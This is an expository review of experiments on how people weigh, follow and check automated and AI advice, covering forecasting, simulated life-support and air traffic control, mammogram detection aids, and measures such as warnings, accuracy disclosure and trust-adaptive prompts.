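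A fall in this weight doesn't prove that the manager has lost faith in the aid. Yaniv (2005) reports in *Receiving Other People's Advice* that people give less weight to advice the further it lies from their own estimate. If the aid gets worse and predicts 500 coats, and she settles on 260, the weight falls to 0.2 even though she has moved further from her own estimate than before. She may have found 500 implausible without forming any opinion of the aid's general quality.

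In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) studied how advisers gain and lose a reputation. They measured how much weight people gave advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions. Advisers' reputations formed quickly and were easier to lose than to gain.

That asymmetry can be reasonable when an adviser is usually right, because an error is then stronger evidence than a correct answer. The reverse is true when an adviser is usually wrong, so a sensible user should then raise their trust more readily than they lower it. People who always lower their trust more readily would be slow to notice that a bad aid had improved.

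### One bad forecast from a program or a person

*Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) compared forecasting advice attributed to a computer with advice attributed to a person. Overall, participants didn't use the person's advice more than the computer's, but after bad advice they reduced their use of the computer's advice more than they did the person's.

*Mortal Versus Machine* (Prahl, 2018) then tested whether this reaction depends on which adviser people had before. The analysis covered 308 people, who each made 20 forecasts about running a hospital's operating rooms, such as what share of next month's gloves should be in small sizes. They saw a graph of past data, made a forecast, received advice and could revise their answer. They then learned how far off they and the adviser had been. The adviser was supposedly either a computer program or an experienced doctor.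 After ten forecasts, a new adviser of the same or the other kind took over.

Prahl set the new adviser's accuracy relative to each participant's own. The advice was worse than the participant's first forecast on the sixth and eighth of the ten trials and better on the rest. Nobody warned participants about the bad advice, but the feedback showed this immediately.

On the seventh forecast, the advice was good again. If participants gave it less weight than before, they were reacting to the adviser's record and not to anything wrong with the new advice. Compared with the average over the first six forecasts, the weight fell in all four groups:

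| New adviser | Adviser it replaced | Fall in weight on the seventh forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Doctor | 0.27 |
| Program | Program | 0.11 |
| Doctor | Doctor | 0.20 |
| Doctor | Program | 0.08 |

Prahl concludes that people judge a program's mistakes more harshly when it has replaced a person. The table does not show that they judge programs more harshly in general. Averaged over both kinds of replacement, the weight fell by about 0.19 for programs and 0.14 for doctors, but it fell more for a doctor who replaced another doctor than for a program that replaced another program.

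Even the effect of replacement is uncertain. Prahl first ran a comparison covering the last four forecasts, which gave weaker results (p = 0.077 for programs and no difference for doctors), and then singled out the seventh. A further study in the dissertation, with 367 more people making forecasts for a refugee agency, found no effect of replacement on how much people used the advice.

Participants also did not abandon the program. For programs that replaced a doctor, the reported averages imply that participants gave the advice a weight of about 0.61 over the first six forecasts, 0.33 on the seventh and 0.51 over the last three. They restored most of the lost weight within a few forecasts, although the program gave bad advice again on the eighth.

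That recovery was sensible because the advice was better than the participant's own forecast four times out of five. Participants lost more by underusing the good advice than they could have gained by becoming permanently suspicious.

Participants also rated each adviser after ten forecasts. They rated a program's advice as worse than that of the adviser before it, whether that was a doctor or another program. The second adviser was apparently no less accurate than the first in either case, so these ratings are not evidence that anyone had recognised a decline. The ratings also did not predict how much weight people gave to the advice.

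### An assistant built to give bad advice

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave people bad advice without showing them any outcomes. In November 2023, 991 participants could each consult a chatbot while answering six questions about the end of December, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean that month.

One group used a chatbot built on GPT-4 Turbo and instructed to follow the methods of highly accurate human forecasters. A second group used the same model, but instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events usually happen). The control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. The researchers described the website only as a language-model assistant and did not disclose the planted biases.

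When the researchers asked the two GPT-4 assistants for direct answers, the biased one was less accurate on every question. All its forecasts were too high, by 13% to 471%, while the better assistant's were off by 4% to 55%. Yet people with the biased assistant had a lower average error than the control group. The errors below are in units of the control group's standard deviation on each question.

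| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error, without the bitcoin question | Average of median errors, without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good forecasting methods | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Deliberately biased | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The researchers also analysed the results without a question about the computing power of the bitcoin network. Many participants seem to have misunderstood this question, and some may have given the price of a bitcoin instead. The median answer to that question was about 100,000 times higher with the biased assistant, which made it much closer to the truth.

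Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that even a noisy assistant can help, but the last column suggests otherwise for the typical user. Wild guesses affect averages far more than medians, and by the median the biased assistant's users did nearly twice as badly as the control group. The assistant probably kept some people from giving absurd answers but pulled many others' estimates too high. An estimate that is 50% too high still helps someone who has no idea how many commercial flights take off in a day, but not someone who already has a rough idea.

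The medians suggest that people followed the biased advice, but they don't show whether people doubted it. Schoenegger and colleagues don't describe any forecasts made before the conversation, so weight of advice can't be calculated. Participants had no second assistant for comparison, and the outcomes came more than five weeks later, so they could judge the assistant only by their own knowledge and by how it presented its answers.

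In that position, people may rely on signals that have little to do with accuracy. *Trust is a two way street* (2025) suggests that one such signal is how much the adviser seems to trust the advisee. Another could be the adviser's confidence, and the researchers had instructed this assistant to be overconfident.

### Knowing the error rate and following anyway

Short's two snow forecast experiments come closer to measuring what users knew. The analysis included 363 students, who each saw ten forecasts from each of two fictitious weather services. Both services were right about the school decision either 70% or 90% of the time, but Short did not tell students these figures. After every decision, students learned how much snow had fallen and whether the forecast had pointed to the right choice.

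At the end, students estimated how often the forecasts had been wrong:

| Experiment | True error rate | Average estimate | Forecasts followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 32% | About 85% |
| 1 | 10% | 16% | About 90% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% | About 82% |
| 2 | 10% | 18% | About 90% |

On average, students with the less reliable services knew how unreliable those services were, but followed their advice almost as often as other students followed the better services. They also trusted the services less overall, by about a third of a point on a six-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.8 points in the second when they saw the forecast alone. Because each service's accuracy stayed constant, these results show that people can learn an error rate from feedback, but don't show that they would notice if it rose.

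Short argues that students depended too much on the services that were right 70% of the time, because they should have followed them about 70% of the time. But someone with no other information should follow such a forecast every time, which would make them right on 70% of decisions. Following a random 70% of the forecasts and going against the rest would make them right on only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Following a mediocre aid closely is a mistake only for a user who has a better source of information or can tell which forecasts are wrong.

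The experiments also varied the reason for the errors. One of each student's two services showed the weather data behind its forecasts. In the first experiment, the data matched the forecast even when the forecast was wrong, as if the weather had been unpredictable. In the second, the data matched the snow that later fell, as if the service had misread the data, so a careful user could have caught some of the errors beforehand.

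In that second experiment, students followed forecasts less often when they could see the data, mainly with the 70% services. But their decisions were no more accurate, so they must have rejected many good forecasts along with the bad ones. The data were hard to use because two warning signs out of four could mean anything from four to six inches, and nobody told students how to convert signs into inches. Although students followed the 70% service less when they could see its data, they rated their trust in it nearly half a point higher.

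### Dropping good algorithms and keeping poor ones

These results seem to conflict with a well-known finding about forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called people's tendency to prefer human forecasters to better-performing algorithms "algorithm aversion". In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), they write that people avoid such algorithms especially after learning that the algorithms are imperfect. According to Prahl, people in the 2015 experiments avoided the algorithm even when they knew that the human had made more or worse errors.

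Other research has found people too willing to take advice. Leong (2017) describes an "optimism bias" in people's judgements of advisers and considers two possible causes: overly high initial expectations and a tendency to interpret later evidence in the adviser's favour. Forecasts are easy to interpret favourably because a user can blame almost any miss on bad luck.

Visible outcomes explain part of the difference. The users of the biased chatbot saw no errors, so they couldn't react to any. In Prahl's experiment, where outcomes appeared at once, people gave the adviser less weight on the next forecast after an error. But seeing errors doesn't always make people give up an aid. Short's students saw three errors in ten forecasts and still followed more than four fifths of the forecasts. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites a study by Dijkstra in which people still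 preferred a computer system's advice to a human's after seeing the system make mistakes.

How people respond to a flawed algorithm also seems to depend on the options they have. Someone who must choose between an algorithm and a human forecaster can act on a small loss of confidence only by dropping the algorithm altogether. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Prahl's participants could always modify the forecasts, and they gave the advice less weight for a while without rejecting it.

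The two findings also depend on different standards. Algorithm aversion means using a good aid less than its accuracy justifies, and over-reliance means using a poor aid more than its accuracy justifies. A person who relies equally on both aids can therefore show aversion to the good one and over-reliance on the poor one.

Suppose a user's forecasts are typically off by 10 units and an aid's by 5, with independent errors that are as often too high as too low. The best weight to give the aid is 0.8, so a user who always gives both forecasts equal weight looks averse to algorithms. If the aid's typical error rises to 20, the best weight falls to 0.2, and the same user looks over-reliant. The typical error of their combined forecast doubles from 5.6 to 11.2, slightly worse than the 10 they would manage alone. Abandoning the aid would help a little, but lowering its weight to 0.2 would cut the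 typical error further, to 8.9.

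## A single failure after a long run of correct output

Short's students saw enough wrong forecasts to learn how often each weather service erred. People whose aid is almost never wrong can't learn its error rate this way. An aid with error rate *e* is right *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, so an aid that errs on 14% of cases will still produce 20 correct outputs in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 correct outputs in a row.

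Users of a very reliable aid also have less reason to check it. If the aid errs once in 1,000 cases and each check takes ten seconds, catching one error takes nearly three hours. That may be worthwhile if the error could bring down an aircraft, but not if it would only let a scratched phone pass inspection.

Molloy and Parasuraman pointed out in 1996 that researchers usually plant several failures in one session, whereas a nearly perfect system rarely fails. People often miss the first failure and do better on later ones, so their average detection rate over several failures will overstate how well they would catch a rare one.

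### Monitoring alongside other duties

The classic experiments on this problem included repeated failures. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability, defined as the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

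After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching malfunctions it missed than those whose automation varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues attribute this to complacency. But when participants only had to monitor the system, they caught these malfunctions very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. So the malfunctions were easy enough to see, and people overlooked them because they were busy with other tasks.

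A long good record can't fully explain the complacency, because some of the automation with constant reliability was consistently poor, and its users had plenty of misses to learn from. Perhaps people settle into a routine of occasional checks while reliability stays the same, and a spell of extra misses breaks the routine. Participants caught more of the individual misses when reliability varied, but this doesn't show that any of them knew it was alternating.

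A low catch rate does not prove that people divided their attention badly. Someone with two other tasks may be right to look less often at a monitor that usually works. To judge whether people check too little, researchers need to know what those people looked at and what they needed to look at.

### A wrong diagnosis in a life-support system

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded both in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Nine kinds of fault could occur in its oxygen and nitrogen supplies. When an alarm came on, the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

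One group of 14 students worked without an aid throughout. Three other groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed each fault. One version gave only the diagnosis, another also listed the actions to take, and the most automated version carried out those actions once the student confirmed. The researchers told students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

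The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly, then misdiagnosed the 19th. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. In the group without an aid, one of 14 misdiagnosed the same fault. That group had spent longer diagnosing faults by hand, but the aided students probably hadn't lost skill, because they were no worse at diagnosis when they later had to work without an aid.

The share of people who followed the wrong diagnosis ranged from 36% with the most automated aid to 50% with the version that listed actions. With 14 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. Two earlier studies by the Berlin group used a similar task and found rates of 21% and 75%, so 43% isn't a general estimate of how often people follow a first wrong diagnosis.

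### What the click records revealed

To see one of the system's readings, a student had to click on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph, which then showed its data for ten seconds. The researchers had worked out in advance which readings a person needed to confirm each fault. Simple faults required two readings, and harder ones required three or four. The most complex required two readings and two control actions, whose effects showed which of two possible faults was present. The computer logged everything a student opened between the alarm and the first repair order, so the researchers could calculate what share of the necessary checks the student had made.

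When the aid's diagnosis was correct, students made 93.5% of the necessary checks on average, and this share did not fall significantly over time. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which was sensible. Neglect was clearest among students with the most automated aid, who often skipped the control actions needed to confirm complex faults. These students also reported the largest drop in workload, so having less to do didn't lead them to check more.

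Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so skipped checks do not explain most of these cases. Manzey and colleagues also found that students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they had during earlier faults, while those who missed it spent about the same time as usual.

The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that these students failed to take in what they saw. Students who caught the error probably slowed down because they had already noticed something odd. A student who saw the contradiction and quickly dismissed it would also have kept to the usual pace.

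### Three ways to follow a wrong diagnosis

A second experiment addressed this ambiguity by asking students what they had seen. Eighty-eight engineering students used the most automated version of the aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected its final, wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation. They asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had checked and how those readings related to one another. By comparing the answers with the click log, they could separate three explanations for following the aid:

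| Explanation | What the log and answers showed | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Too little checking | The student had not made all the necessary checks | 6 |
| Looking without taking it in | The student had made every check but could not correctly report what the readings showed | 4 |
| Discounting contrary information | The student had made every check and reported the contradiction correctly | 1 |

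Three of the four students in the middle row had opened the nitrogen flow reading, which was much lower than normal. Afterwards they said it had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis had been right. From the click log alone, they would have looked like careful checkers. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people look straight at something and fail to see it.

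It is also possible that these students saw the low reading, thought little of it and later reconstructed a normal one from the diagnosis they had just accepted. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, all but four recalled the necessary readings, but they had good reason to, since those readings were why they had rejected it. The experiment shows fairly clearly that opening the right information is not enough, though four people are too few to show how common this kind of error is.

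Only one student knowingly went against the readings, and that student could not clearly say why. This was the rarest of the three kinds of error, and it may be the one people have in mind when they say that someone trusted a machine over the evidence.

### How much the earlier record mattered

The second experiment also varied the aid's record before the final failure. Half of the students saw five correct diagnoses before it, and half saw 20. Within each half, some students also saw one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session.

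| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

An earlier failure reduced the share of students who followed the final wrong diagnosis from 20.5% to 4.5%, a statistically significant difference. A longer run of correct diagnoses had no significant effect. Among students who had seen no failure, fewer followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five, which doesn't fit the idea that every correct output makes users slightly less careful.

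But Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that 20 diagnoses over two hours is a short record compared with months or years at work. Bailey (2004) concludes in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* that extensive experience with a highly reliable system, along with a more complex task, may make people much worse at noticing unexpected states.

Students' trust followed the aid's record more closely than their errors did. Among those who saw no early failure, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, then fell sharply after the final failure to slightly below where it had started. Part of that fall may have come from the questions about the wrong diagnosis, which students answered before giving their last rating. Students who saw a failure at the start had no such prompt, but their trust also dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover.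 That isn't obviously an overreaction, since an aid that is right 95% of the time would be expected to make one error in 20 diagnoses.

These students also kept checking after their trust had recovered. Over the four blocks they made 97.4% of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0% among students who had not yet seen a failure, and the gap did not close. The trust ratings alone would not have shown this lasting effect of the early failure.

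### One failure and a lasting decline

Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had no good grounds for concluding that the aid had got worse. An aid with a constant accuracy of 95% has about a 40% chance of getting 18 diagnoses in a row right, and it will eventually get one wrong. The researchers had also told students that the aid was not perfect, so one error was consistent with what they already believed.

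One error can be strong evidence of a decline only if the aid used to be nearly perfect. Suppose its accuracy falls to 90%. If it used to be right 99% of the time, an error is now ten times as likely, which is short of the 20-to-1 limit. An error is 100 times as likely if the aid used to be right 99.9% of the time. Even then, an observer who reports a decline after every error will make a false report about once in every 1,000 cases if the aid's accuracy hasn't changed.

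A single-failure experiment therefore measures how likely people are to act on the first wrong output, before they can recognise any decline. The 43% miss rate in the first experiment is less worrying for a lasting fault than for an isolated one. If students had the same independent 43% chance of missing each wrong diagnosis, 92% would catch at least one of the first three. Judging by the effect of an early failure in the second experiment, they would probably be less likely to miss later errors.

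In this simulation, even students who missed the error would normally soon have discovered it, because the alarm light stayed red after a wrong repair. A mammogram reader who misses the same tumour as the aid gets no such signal and could miss many in a row.

An experiment with one failure can't measure how many errors users would need to see before deciding that the aid had deteriorated, or how often they would decide this about an unchanged aid. It does allow a limited check on whether users reject correct outputs. With the aid, students ordered the right repair for nearly 100% of the correctly diagnosed faults, so those who caught the wrong diagnosis were not just overruling the aid at random.

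### Air traffic control with one aid or two

Researchers at the University of Western Australia study the same problem in simulated air traffic control. In the version described in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), participants accept aircraft into a sector, hand them off as they leave and prevent conflicts. Two aircraft are in conflict if they will come within five nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. A lower-level aid highlights pairs at the same altitude on converging paths, some of which will pass safely, and the participant decides what to do. A higher-level aid resolves conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet.

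Each of the 204 students faced 30 conflicts, and the aid failed on six of them. Students with the highlighting aid dealt with the missed conflicts faster than those with the conflict-resolving aid. Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue and trust. They resolved fewer of the missed conflicts after reporting a higher workload than usual for them, and when they were more fatigued. This supports the earlier finding that other duties draw attention away from the automation, but the researchers did not vary workload, and a previous study by the same group found no such effect.

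The results for trust are harder to reconcile with complacency. When students trusted the automation more than they usually did, they resolved more of the conflicts it had missed. In the research group's previous study, a rise in trust had made people slower to respond to failures.

In another of the university's experiments, with 192 participants, the automation failed only once. Some participants had one aid, and others had both. The table compares how many missed the conflict with the number among participants who had only the conflict-resolving aid:

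| Aids available | What failed | Share who missed the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict-resolving aid only | That aid | Baseline |
| Both aids | Conflict-resolving aid only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both aids | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting aid only | That aid | 42 points higher |

When the highlighting still worked, participants also found the failure 23.6 seconds faster than those who had only the conflict-resolving aid. An aircraft flying at 510 knots would cover about 3.3 nautical miles in that time. The highlighting probably helped because it drew attention to a pair of aircraft that the other aid should have separated but hadn't. Participants could see that something was wrong without suspecting the conflict-resolving aid or searching the whole map.

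The large increase in misses when the highlighting failed suggests that participants used it to decide where to look and assumed unhighlighted pairs were safe, much as the mammogram readers seem to have been reassured by unmarked films. The harm was greatest for people who had only the highlighting, perhaps because they had relied on it to find every conflict they resolved. The students in the six-failure experiment may have done better with the same kind of aid because they learned from its repeated failures to check unhighlighted aircraft too.

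Whether a second aid reduces missed conflicts overall depends on how often the two fail together. Let *x* be the share of the conflict-resolving aid's failures in which the highlighting fails as well. Compared with having no highlighting, the change in the share of participants who miss the conflict is

change in percentage points = 15*x* − 8(1 − *x*)

The change is zero when *x* is 8/23, or about 35%. This figure is rough because, if the groups were equal in size, eight points would be only about four people. If the highlighting misses one conflict in 100 and the two aids' errors are independent, *x* is 1%, and participants keep nearly all of the eight-point benefit. But two aids that take aircraft positions from the same faulty sensor could fail together nearly every time, and then adding the highlighting would cause more missed conflicts than it prevented.

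## Attempts to help users notice: warnings, displays, disclosure and training

The highlighting in the air traffic experiment helped people catch another aid's failure, provided the two aids did not fail together. Other researchers have used a single aid and tried warning its users, changing when or how they see its advice, telling them its accuracy, or training them. The aids mostly had constant accuracy, so these experiments show whether the measures protect people from wrong outputs, not whether they help people notice a decline in accuracy.

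### Warier users and more discerning users

A measure meant to help users notice bad advice can make them warier, so that they reject more advice overall, or more discerning, so that they reject more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice. Suppose a user's first answer to a yes/no question conflicts with the aid's in 100 cases, and the aid is right in 80 of them. A user who accepts 80% of the correct advice and 60% of the wrong advice ends up with 72 right answers (64 from accepting correct advice and 8 from rejecting wrong advice). A warier user, who accepts 20 percentage points less of both kinds, gets 60 right, while a more discerning one, who accepts 20 points less of the wrong advice only, gets 76.

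| User | Right answers when the aid is right in 80 of 100 disputes | Right answers when it is right in 40 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 | 56 |
| Warier | 60 | 60 |
| More discerning | 76 | 68 |

The warier user rejects more wrong advice than the original user in both columns, but gets 12 fewer answers right while the aid is good and only four more right once it is poor. On these figures, wariness leads to more right answers overall only if more than three quarters of the disputes occur while the aid is poor.

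An experiment that looks only at wrong advice can't show whether participants recognise errors or are just wary of advice in general. In the art judgements that Liu reanalysed, participants who were more accurate when the AI was wrong tended to be less accurate when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). The correlation was stronger, at −0.61, when Liu measured how much of their original accuracy people kept after seeing wrong advice. The participants who seemed best at resisting errors were apparently largely people who took less advice.

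### Warnings

Telling people that an aid makes mistakes is easy, but it often has little effect. Many of the engineering students in the life-support simulation followed a wrong diagnosis even though they had been told to check every diagnosis.

Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested how strong a warning has to be. They ran three experiments, each with 40 people untrained in reading mammograms. Participants looked for cancers pasted into images of healthy breasts, and the first experiment also included benign lumps. On images with something to find, the aid drew a red box around it 60% of the time, drew the box in the wrong place 20% of the time and drew nothing in the other 20%. It also drew a box on a quarter of the images with nothing to find. The researchers did not tell participants the right answers.

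In the first experiment, half of the participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers. The other half read that the boxes were likely to make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The two groups did not differ significantly in misses or false alarms.

The second experiment used much stronger messages. One group read that the boxes were accurate and should be used. The other read that the boxes were often incorrect and was told "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place and made fewer false alarms when there was a box but no cancer. Both differences were about 0.7 standard deviations and only just significant. When the box was in the right place, the warned group missed no more cancers than the other group.

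The task may have made this apparent discernment easy, because the researchers had chosen cancers that were clearly visible once a person looked at them. A correctly placed box drew participants' attention to something they could recognise, whether or not they trusted the box. On a real mammogram, the marked area may be ambiguous even to an expert, and a reader who distrusts the aid could dismiss it. The warned participants also benefited from not obeying fully, since they still missed the fewest cancers when the box was right.

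The comparison makes it hard to tell how much the warning achieved. Both groups received a message, so part of the difference could come from the encouragement making the other group rely more on the aid. The strong message also combined a fact about the aid with an order to ignore the aid, and either part may have produced the effect.

The strong warning made no significant difference for cancers with no box. Readers' performance in the British CAD study seemed to suffer most in these cases. A warning about the boxes gives people a reason to doubt a box, but not necessarily to search an unmarked image more carefully. Warned participants did not take longer over the images either, averaging 1.6 seconds compared with 1.7 seconds in the other group.

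In the third experiment, only 10% of the images contained a cancer instead of half. The strong warning again reduced false alarms on images with a box, but it no longer reduced misses. Cancers are much rarer than that in screening, so these results give little reason to expect that a warning would help readers find the cancers an aid misses.

### Doubt in the aid's own message

An aid's output can also indicate uncertainty. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the boxes with words beside the image. They divided 152 students into four groups, which each saw 300 mammograms, 30 of them with a cancer. For two groups, the aid labelled suspicious images "Cancer Present", and for the other two, "Cancer Likely". Within each pair, one group saw messages only for suspicious images, and the other also saw an all-clear for the rest, such as "Cancer Absent".

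The softer wording, "Cancer Likely", reduced over-reliance, which the researchers measured as the gap in errors between images that the aid flagged and images that it did not. The gap in missed cancers was smaller, but that can happen because people find more of the unflagged cancers or because they miss more of the flagged ones. Participants who saw "Cancer Likely" were worse overall at telling images with cancer from images without it. Those who got no all-clear messages missed more flagged cancers than unflagged ones, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain.

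The group that saw "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others missed the fewest cancers and had no more false alarms than the other groups. The softer message would have looked better if judged only by the over-reliance gap. The aid flagged 20 of the 30 images with cancer and 90 of the 270 healthy ones, so neither wording was accurate: only 18% of flagged images contained cancer.

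Labelling every unflagged image as free of cancer increased both over-reliance and the total number of missed cancers. The absence of a mark can reassure people, and an explicit label seems to reassure them more.

### Searching first and asking for advice

Users who form their own opinion before seeing the advice have something to compare it with. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, had 20 students search 1,000 mammograms under each of two conditions. In one, the computer's boxes appeared with the image. In the other, students searched the image and answered, then saw it again with any box the computer had drawn and could change their answer. One image in ten contained a cancer.

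Students missed 21% of the cancers when they searched before seeing the boxes and 29% when the boxes appeared from the start, with no significant difference in false alarms. The improvement came mainly from cancers where the box was in the wrong place. When the box was in the right place, searching first raised the miss rate from 6% to 11%. Students may have been reluctant to change their first answer even when the aid was correct.

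The value of searching first therefore depends on how good the aid is. Kunar's aid correctly marked 60% of the cancers. If the aid's failures remained evenly split between misplaced and missing boxes, these figures imply that searching first would no longer be worthwhile once the aid correctly marked more than about 75% to 85% of the cancers. The range reflects uncertainty about how the overall averages weight the different kinds of cancer.

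Searching first did not significantly reduce misses when there was no box. The students' second look was also brief, at about half a second compared with 1.3 seconds for the first, so they probably did not search again. Readers in the British trial had already been told to examine the films before looking at the prompts. An eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, cited by Kunar, gives some support to the suggestion that these readers still relaxed their first search. People in that study looked at less of the image on their first search when they knew that the aid would follow.

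A second experiment, also with 20 students, let them decide whether to see the aid's output after their own search. They asked for it on only 34% of images. The comparison with boxes that appeared at once was as follows:

| When the aid's output appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With the image | 26% | 30% |
| Only if the student asked | 32% | 17% |

When the aid was optional, students could tell images with a cancer from images without one about as well, but they were less likely to say they had seen a cancer. They did not ask for help significantly more often when a cancer was present. Boredom may partly explain why students seldom asked for help. Kunar had to discard 14% of the responses, nearly all because they came within a fifth of a second.

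Letting users choose when to get advice may work better in other tasks. Liu reports that Nair and colleagues found in 2025 that misleading AI advice had less influence on people who had asked for it than on people who had not. People who ask for advice may already have a specific doubt, and may judge the answer by whether it resolves that doubt.

### Telling users the aid's accuracy

With disclosure, users learn how accurate the aid is without having to work it out from its record. The lie-detection experiment in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* tested this with 545 people. They read five transcripts of a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person, and guessed which one was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could keep their own answer or switch. The AI was right on one, two or three of the five, and half of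 the participants learned this number before deciding.

| AI's accuracy | Told? | Switched to the AI's guess | Final accuracy | Change from first guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | 26% | −5 points |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | 25% | +0.4 points |
| 40% | No | 24% | 38% | −2 points |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | 44% | +2 points |
| 60% | No | 25% | 48% | about +10 points |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | 46% | about +10 points |

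Disclosure reduced switching when the AI was poor and made little difference when it was good. A useful measure should have this selective effect, which a general warning can't produce. With the 20% AI, accuracy fell by five points in the uninformed group but didn't fall in the informed group.

Yet the two groups finished with almost the same accuracy. Before either had heard about the AI, the informed group was right on about 25% of its first guesses and the other group on about 31%. That gap was probably due to chance, but people who start with fewer right answers have fewer to lose by switching. The other group's five-point loss is therefore weaker evidence that disclosure protected the informed group than it first appears.

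Participants could not make full use of the figure either. Random guessing among three contestants is right a third of the time, so a pick by an AI that is right 20% of the time is evidence against that contestant. Someone who rejected the AI's pick and guessed between the other two would be right 40% of the time, but participants could submit only their own first guess or the AI's.

The uninformed participants also estimated how many of the five guesses the AI had got right. Their average estimate was about three, whether the true number was one, two or three. They had no outcome feedback and found the task hard, so they could learn almost nothing about the AI's quality from its answers. Their willingness to switch also hardly differed between the three AIs. They seem to have relied on what they expected of AI in general.

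### Displays that show the basis for advice

A display can help users judge a particular output by showing them the information behind it, which researchers call transparency. Tatasciore and Loft (2025), in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, compared low and high transparency in a task where people managed missions by uncrewed vehicles and agreed or disagreed with automated advice. They also gave some participants feedback on their trust, telling them to take their time and check the display if their trust was inappropriate.

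Liu reports that greater transparency made people more accurate in using the automation, while feedback on trust added little. Accurate use includes both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so an improvement is better evidence that people can tell good advice from bad than a fall in acceptance would be. The weaker effect of feedback is unsurprising, because being told to check carefully helps only if the display contains something worth checking.

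Showing users more information does not always help them tell good advice from bad. The weather data shown with the snow forecasts did not improve students' decisions because the data were too hard to interpret, and visual explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model. A display probably helps most when users can easily compare it with the advice.

### Pauses and reasons for doubt

People who trust an aid highly may need different help from people who distrust it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked users to rate their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after every problem, and used the latest rating to decide how the AI presented its next answer. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems, answering each one before and after seeing the AI's advice and then learning the correct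 answer.

Doctors' trust in the AI was closely linked to what they did when it disagreed with them. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

One measure made people wait ten seconds before giving their final answer whenever their trust was above 8. On the science questions, this reduced acceptance of wrong advice and improved decisions. A similar delay for people with low trust, with the screen displaying a message that the AI was thinking, did not help. The first delay may have worked because it gave people time to reconsider the problem, whereas the second came before they had seen any advice.

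Another approach gave trusting users one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. When users' trust was high and the AI disagreed with their first answer, acceptance of wrong advice fell by 10% to 23%, depending on the task and the AI. The combined rate of accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice fell by 19% to 36%. Because the combined rate generally fell further, users seem to have also rejected less right advice, which greater wariness could not explain. The reasons were specific to each case, so users could evaluate them.

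Showing these reasons all the time helped less. In one version of the science task, where the AI overstated its confidence, trusting users did worse when they always saw reasons than when they saw none. People may stop paying attention to objections that appear with every answer, even correct ones.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested a real language model, Llama 3.1, which gave users reasons to doubt its advice when their trust was high and reasons supporting it when their trust was low. Among trusting users, acceptance of wrong advice fell from 56% to 42%. Among distrustful users, rejection of right advice fell from 65% to 44%. Each group had only 30 people, and the measures may have changed who reported high or low trust later in the session, so the people compared may not be entirely alike.

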